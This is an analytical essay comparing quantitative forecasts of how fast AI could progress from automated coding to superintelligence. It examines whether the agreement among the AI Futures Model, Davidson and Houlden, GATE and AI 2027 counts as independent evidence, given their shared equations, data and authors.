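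The gap between 20% and 38% is also smaller than it looks. Davidson and Houlden's 20% is roughly their chance of ten years of progress in one year. That chance rose by about ten percentage points when Davidson reran the model with a more distant ceiling, and a growing supply of chips would raise it further. With both changes, the two models might give similar odds for AI 2027's median.

The AI Futures Model may slightly understate the chance of extreme speed, because it never lets the doubling ratio fall below 0.5. The group considers this a minor limitation. At a constant ratio of 0.5, the equation already reaches infinity in twice the time the first doubling takes.

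Two older models, Davidson's framework and GATE, simulate the period after full automation, but AI Futures Project notes that neither model's developers claim it does this well. That is a good reason to leave GATE's plateau out of any average of takeoff estimates. The group also objects that Davidson and Houlden convert all progress into extra parallel workers, which it calls a much less natural unit than research taste. Taste does describe the fastest takeoffs more directly, but it is harder to measure than efficiency improvements, which have a long record, because there is no record of taste beyond the human range.

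### Fast runs and runs that fizzle

The medians of these distributions hardly describe a typical takeoff. In the AI Futures Model with Lifland's inputs, 43% of runs reach ASI within three years of automated coding and half within about five, so only about 7% take between three and five years.

The estimates differ because of r, or whatever a model uses in its place. The table shows Davidson and Houlden's median run repeated with r set to each quartile of their range, so a quarter of their draws are below the first value and a quarter are above the last.

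| Starting r | Thousandfold gain | Millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 2.5 years | 170 years |
| 1.2 | 6 months | 15 months |
| 2.1 | 3.4 months | 4 months |

For the millionfold gain, varying r alone across the middle half of its range gives times from four months to 170 years. The central figure of 15 months is typical of neither the runs that explode nor those that stall. The 170-year figure is unrealistic because chip capacity would not stay fixed that long. If it kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the same run would take about eight years.

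When so few runs lie near the median, a small change in the odds can move it a lot. If seven in every hundred runs of the AI Futures Model switched from slow to fast, its median would fall from five years to three. A shift of several years in the median between two versions of a model may therefore reflect only a modest change in the estimated odds of an explosion. The chance that takeoff takes less than a year is a steadier basis for comparison. It is 26% in the AI Futures Model and a little under half in the AI 2027 forecast, whose median is 13 months.

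### Where the estimates meet and where they part

If returns to software research are well above 1 and a lack of experiments doesn't slow research, every model that can represent an explosion gives a short takeoff. The thousandfold gain takes three to six months in AI 2027, Davidson's framework and the faster runs of Davidson and Houlden. Davidson's toy model reaches superintelligence in about a year. Even the growth model by Davidson and colleagues, which covers the whole economy, reaches its singularity within six years.

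The models don't agree on whether the conditions hold:

| Source | What the probability covers | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, Lifland's inputs | Better research taste alone speeds up successive doublings | 38% |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency and capability both improve fast enough | 49% |
| Davidson and Houlden | r starts above 1 | 58% |
| Davidson, 2023 | Software accelerates on roughly fixed chips | 65% |

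The four estimates assume different conditions, so they can't simply be averaged. Lifland's condition is the narrowest because it excludes any help from chips or coding, while Tadepalli's ignores experiment compute. Even so, all four estimates leave a large chance that progress speeds up once, when AI takes over the research, and then gradually slows.

Outside this group, opinions differ even more about how far an explosion would go. Davidson and Houlden contrast their forecast with the views of Bostrom, who found a transition of days or weeks plausible, and of Erdil and Barnett, who doubt that a software explosion would last beyond one order of magnitude. If Erdil and Barnett are right, software progress would stall long before the thousandfold gain, and reaching superintelligence would depend on more chips.

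The economic forecasts differ the most. GATE's economy grows more than 30% a year around full automation, while growth in Jones and Tonetti's slow version reaches only 2.5% by 2075. Choosing a common software interval doesn't reconcile them, because a thousandfold gain in the efficiency of AI software could fit either forecast.

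## Whether agreement between the models is independent evidence

Most of the software models allow a takeoff of about a year or less, although they start from different milestones and calculate the duration in different ways. This suggests a simple argument for expecting a fast takeoff:

1. Several groups built their models separately.
2. Most of the models allow a fast takeoff.
3. Models that people build separately rarely agree by chance.
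4. So a fast takeoff is likely.

The takeoff models' authors work closely together and rely on much of the same evidence, so agreement between the models is less reassuring than it would be if they had worked independently.

### Authors and reviewers

Davidson wrote the compute-centric framework, co-wrote Forethought's main papers on a software intelligence explosion, and led the 2026 growth model with linked research sectors. Epoch AI built GATE on his framework. Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote the AI 2027 forecast and worked on the AI Futures Model. The AI 2027 team had earlier written and scrapped a practice scenario whose takeoff came from a simplified version of Davidson's framework.

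The same people also comment on one another's drafts. Davidson and Houlden thank Lifland, Greenblatt and William MacAskill for feedback, Rose Hadshar for help with the writing, and Kokotajlo for help with a diagram. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page lists Greenblatt, MacAskill and Hadshar among the reviewers of AI 2027. Tadepalli thanks Davidson, Trammell and Cunningham.

The fact that two models had some of the same reviewers is weak evidence that they make the same mistakes. Hundreds of people reviewed AI 2027, including the prominent AI sceptic Gary Marcus, and Greenblatt thought that GATE's takeoff was too slow and AI 2027's somewhat too fast. But when modellers read one another's work, it can influence which answers seem reasonable to them. When Kokotajlo and Lifland arrived at returns to research (r) of about 4, they checked the figure against Davidson's calculations and described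 it as high but "not wildly off".

### Equations and data

Tadepalli points out that both Forethought papers and the AI Futures Model use a growth model like Jones's from 1995. So do GATE, Kwa's model for METR and Tadepalli's own. The AI 2027 forecast is a partial exception, because Kokotajlo and Lifland directly guessed how long human researchers would take to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), but calculated the later steps with what they call a "Davidson-style function" for diminishing returns.

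In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) argue that this equation may not work for a takeoff. Jones designed it for a whole economy, in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year. In a takeoff, research labour could grow by orders of magnitude within a few years. Ho and Whitfill also object, as Trammell does, that the equation has no limit on parallel research. If such a limit matters, every model that leaves it out predicts too fast a takeoff for the same reason.

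The models also share data. Davidson and Houlden write that both Forethought papers "draw heavily" on 2024 estimates of r by Besiroglu and co-authors at Epoch AI. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) explains how to make such estimates and why they are unreliable.

One difficulty is deciding whose work to count. For computer chess, one could count only the people who work on the best chess programs, or everyone who works on game-playing programs. In a new field, the smaller group often grows much faster because it starts from almost nothing. Suppose software efficiency grows by 30% a year, the smaller group by 40% and the larger one by 10%. Dividing the growth in efficiency by the growth in the group gives an r of 0.75 for the smaller group and 3 for the larger one.

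An even more basic problem is that the data often don't show that research effort matters at all. Erdil and colleagues test measures of effort against a version of the equation in which λ is zero, so that extra effort has no effect, and often no measure fits the record of progress significantly better. Research may still matter, but such data can't determine r precisely. They write that the measurement problems appear "largely intractable with current techniques".

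Even researchers who accept the same estimates of r disagree about how to apply them when the number of chips is fixed. Ho and Whitfill estimate that companies spend about two-thirds of their research money on computing power and one-third on people. They argue that if only labour grows, r should fall to a third of its measured value, which puts all their estimates below 1. Davidson and Houlden correct for the same problem but reduce r only from 4 to 3. If they used Ho and Whitfill's correction and kept their own later adjustments, their median r would be about 0.5 instead of 1.2, and software progress would slow from the start. One mistake in reading the historical data could therefore affect several forecasts at once. Ho and Whitfill's two-thirds is also a guess, though, so this comparison doesn't show that Davidson and Houlden are wrong.

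The estimates of how much automation would initially speed up research overlap even more. Davidson and Houlden list six figures, three of which come from AI 2027. Two others come from a survey of five researchers that Kokotajlo and Lifland apparently also used, since both papers report that the researchers' average answer was 5 when asked directly and 14 when they considered each source of speed-up separately. Only the sixth, from a simple equation, is unconnected to the AI 2027 forecast. Agreement about the initial speed-up is therefore mostly agreement between people who consulted the same few sources.

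### Where the models do differ

The models differ in ways that make it less likely that they are all wrong for the same reason. Kokotajlo and Lifland's guesses about how long people would need to reach each milestone could be wrong even if Epoch's data on algorithms were perfect, and vice versa. The AI Futures Model depends on how fast AI acquires research taste, which the other models don't include.

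FutureSearch's forecasters are a somewhat more independent check, because they are not part of the AI 2027 team. Three of them estimated the step from SAR to superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR). Their median was 11.5 years of human research, compared with Kokotajlo and Lifland's 19, but they expected the step to take one year with AI's help, compared with 0.3 years in the AI 2027 forecast. Dividing one median by the other suggests that they expected AI to make research about 12 times as fast on average, while the AI 2027 forecast implies more than 60 times. Both groups expected a fast transition, but they disagreed about how much AI would speed up research. Three people are a small sample, and they used milestones that Kokotajlo and Lifland had defined.

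### How much correlated estimates are worth

Suppose several models give equally reliable estimates, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ (rho). A correlation of 0 means that one model's error is no guide to another's, and a correlation of 1 means that they are always wrong together. Averaging n such estimates is as useful as averaging this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

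The formula comes from the variance of an average, which measures how far the average tends to be from the truth. If each estimate has variance V, the average of n independent estimates has variance V/n. If the errors have correlation ρ, the variance rises to V · (1 + (n − 1) · ρ) / n, because the shared part of the error does not cancel out.

For five models with a correlation of 0.8, the result is 5/4.2, or about 1.2 independent models. Adding more models of the same kind barely helps:

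| Number of models | Correlation 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 20 | 4.2 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

If a single model's duration is typically wrong by a factor of 4, averaging five independent models reduces the typical error to a factor of about 1.9. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the typical error of the average is still a factor of 3.6.

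The 0.8 is only an illustration, because nobody can measure the correlation between the errors of takeoff models before a takeoff happens. Tadepalli's results give a rough idea of how much one shared input could matter, since in his model the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about an explosion. If the same input caused 45% of the error variance in five models that shared nothing else, their errors would have a correlation of 0.45, and the five would provide about as much evidence as 1.8 independent models.

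Models can share an error and still give different answers. If every modeller used twice the true value of r, their estimates could range from months to years and all be too short. Differences between the published estimates therefore don't show that the models are independent.

Independence matters even more when each model gives only moderate support to a conclusion. The models that estimate the chance of accelerating software progress put it close to 50%, so they allow a fast takeoff without making it likely. Suppose four forecasters each start with a 10% probability of an explosion and then find evidence that raises it to 50%. Combining their evidence raises the probability to over 99% if the evidence is independent, but leaves it at 50% if all four found the same evidence.

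### Robustness in biology and climate science

Scientists in other fields have long argued about what to conclude when simplified models agree. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), the biologist Richard Levins recommended studying the same question with several models that simplify nature in different ways. He argued that if the models all give a similar result, that result probably doesn't depend on any one simplification.

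Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober argued in 1993 that agreement between models guarantees a true conclusion only if at least one of them is true. If all of them are false, they may agree because they share a feature that the world lacks. This argument applies to the takeoff models, since none of their developers thinks the equations are literally true, and some of the equations reach infinity.

The philosopher Michael Weisberg's 2006 paper *Robustness Analysis* defends a more limited use of agreement. One of its examples is a pesticide that kills both an insect pest and its predators. In many models of predators and prey, the pesticide leaves the pest more common relative to its predators. Comparing the models helps researchers find the structure that produces this result. They can then conclude that the result will occur wherever that structure exists, if nothing else interferes. But they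 have to study a particular farm to find out whether the structure exists there.

Weisberg's approach fits the takeoff models well. The models' agreement supports the conditional claim that takeoff will be fast if r stays well above 1 and researchers don't run short of experiments. It can't show that either condition will hold in an AI company. The argument at the start of this section omits these conditions, so it draws a conclusion about the world that the agreement supports only within the models.

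Climate scientists face a similar problem on a larger scale, because research centres borrow code and ideas from one another. In 2011 David Masson and Reto Knutti grouped climate models by the similarity of their results and obtained something like a family tree, in which models from the same centre were often close together. That year, Christopher Pennell and Thomas Reichler estimated that 24 leading climate models were equivalent to only about eight independent ones. By the formula above, an average correlation of less than 0.1 would produce that reduction.

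Climate scientists can estimate this dependence because they can measure each model's errors against many decades of weather records. Takeoff modellers have no such record, so they can list what their models share but can't calculate how many independent models they have.

### Three methods for dating automated coding

In AI Futures Project's August 2026 update, Kokotajlo wrote that he was struck that three ways of predicting when the Automated Coder would arrive had given "basically the same answer, independently". The methods used METR's time horizons, AI companies' revenue and coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up programmers. He said he had guessed the inputs without working out the results in his head, and the team had then done the calculations. The agreement made him slightly more confident.

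The three methods use different data, but only to estimate how much effective compute the Automated Coder requires. The rest of the AI Futures Model is the same for all three, so if its forecasts of computing power or algorithmic progress are wrong, all three dates are wrong. Kokotajlo also chose the inputs for all three methods, so any tendency of his to expect fast or slow progress could affect each of them.

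Kokotajlo had a lot of freedom in choosing his inputs for coding uplift. In the simple version of the method, he used a current uplift of 2, a gain from AI that doubles every five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, which gave a date of May 2028. Changing only the doubling time to about three and a half months, as Anthropic's employee surveys suggested, would move the date to November 2027. Using the full model's median uplift of 32 for an Automated Coder would instead move it to September 2028, and using a current uplift of 1.2, the upper end of the range in a METR study, would move it to May 2029. Kokotajlo had reasons for his choices, including METR's own view that its figures were too low, but a forecaster with this much freedom could reach a familiar date without intending to.

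The update acknowledges in a footnote that the forecasters might have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views" when they chose inputs, although they tried not to look at the results first. Lifland did see the results of the simplified uplift model before he set his inputs for that method, so "independently" was too strong a word. Choosing inputs before seeing the results prevents forecasters from deliberately matching the dates, but it doesn't remove the assumptions that all three calculations share.

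Less than three months later, METR's evidence of unexpectedly fast progress at Anthropic led Lifland and colleagues to revise their forecasts. The evidence concerned the pace of research and didn't directly test the three coding dates, but it shows that three methods can agree while the model they share is badly wrong about something closely related. Here the model had underestimated the speed of progress, so shared errors can also make forecasts too slow.

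### Replies to the charge of dependence

Models that share the Jones equation can reach different conclusions, so the equation doesn't guarantee a fast takeoff. Cunningham and colleagues start from it and calculate that AI's feedback loops are not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration. In Tadepalli's version, an explosion occurs in just under half of the simulations. Progress also slows down in many runs of Davidson and Houlden's simulation.

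Agreement between the models isn't independent evidence. If the same equation can produce either outcome, the outcome depends on the numbers that modellers put into it, and many of those come from the same sources. The equation also makes some outcomes impossible. For example, no value of r can represent a hard limit on parallel research.

Another reply is that modellers share data because few good data exist. Using a worse source merely to be different would make a forecast more independent but probably less accurate. This is a fair defence of using Epoch's estimates, which are a sensible starting point, but another model that uses them doesn't add evidence that they are correct.

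Comparing the models still helps show which assumptions matter. In runs where progress accelerates, AI 2027's estimates of human research time and Davidson and Houlden's historical data lead to similar speeds, so a reader who is confident of acceleration can worry less about which method is better. Davidson and Houlden's model and the AI Futures Model disagree about the effect of retraining, which therefore needs closer study.

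### Evidence with different sources of error

New evidence adds most when its errors would have different causes from the existing models' errors. Another simulation that used Epoch's estimate of r would add little, even if its equations looked very different. Measuring r by another method would add more, especially if the result could have contradicted the forecast.

Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and comparing how much each group improves an algorithm. Because chance would decide who got more chips, this would separate the effect of computing power from that of hiring more people, which the historical data cannot do. They also propose testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs work in large ones. If so, a shortage of chips would hold back research less. They warn that testing this at the scale of the largest models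 would require as much computing power as a leading company uses to train one, so very few organisations could do it.

Companies' internal records could also provide separate evidence. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people and computing power, and what share of technical advances AI produces. They found no public data on one important quantity, the computing power that companies use to run AI for research. These records would replace some of the proxies that the current models share, such as counts of published papers.

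Comparing forecasts with later events is another check, because the modellers don't control the outcome. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and later raised the figure to 75%. They still had to decide how to combine the results. Averaging categories of predictions gave 58–66%, while the mean of the individual predictions was 75% and the median was 84%. A grader outside the team, using a method chosen before the results were known, would make this check more independent.

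Forecasters could have people who have not seen one another's estimates choose the models' inputs, and record those choices before anyone runs the simulations. This would not correct a wrong equation or poor data, but it would show how much of the agreement remains when the forecasters can't influence one another.
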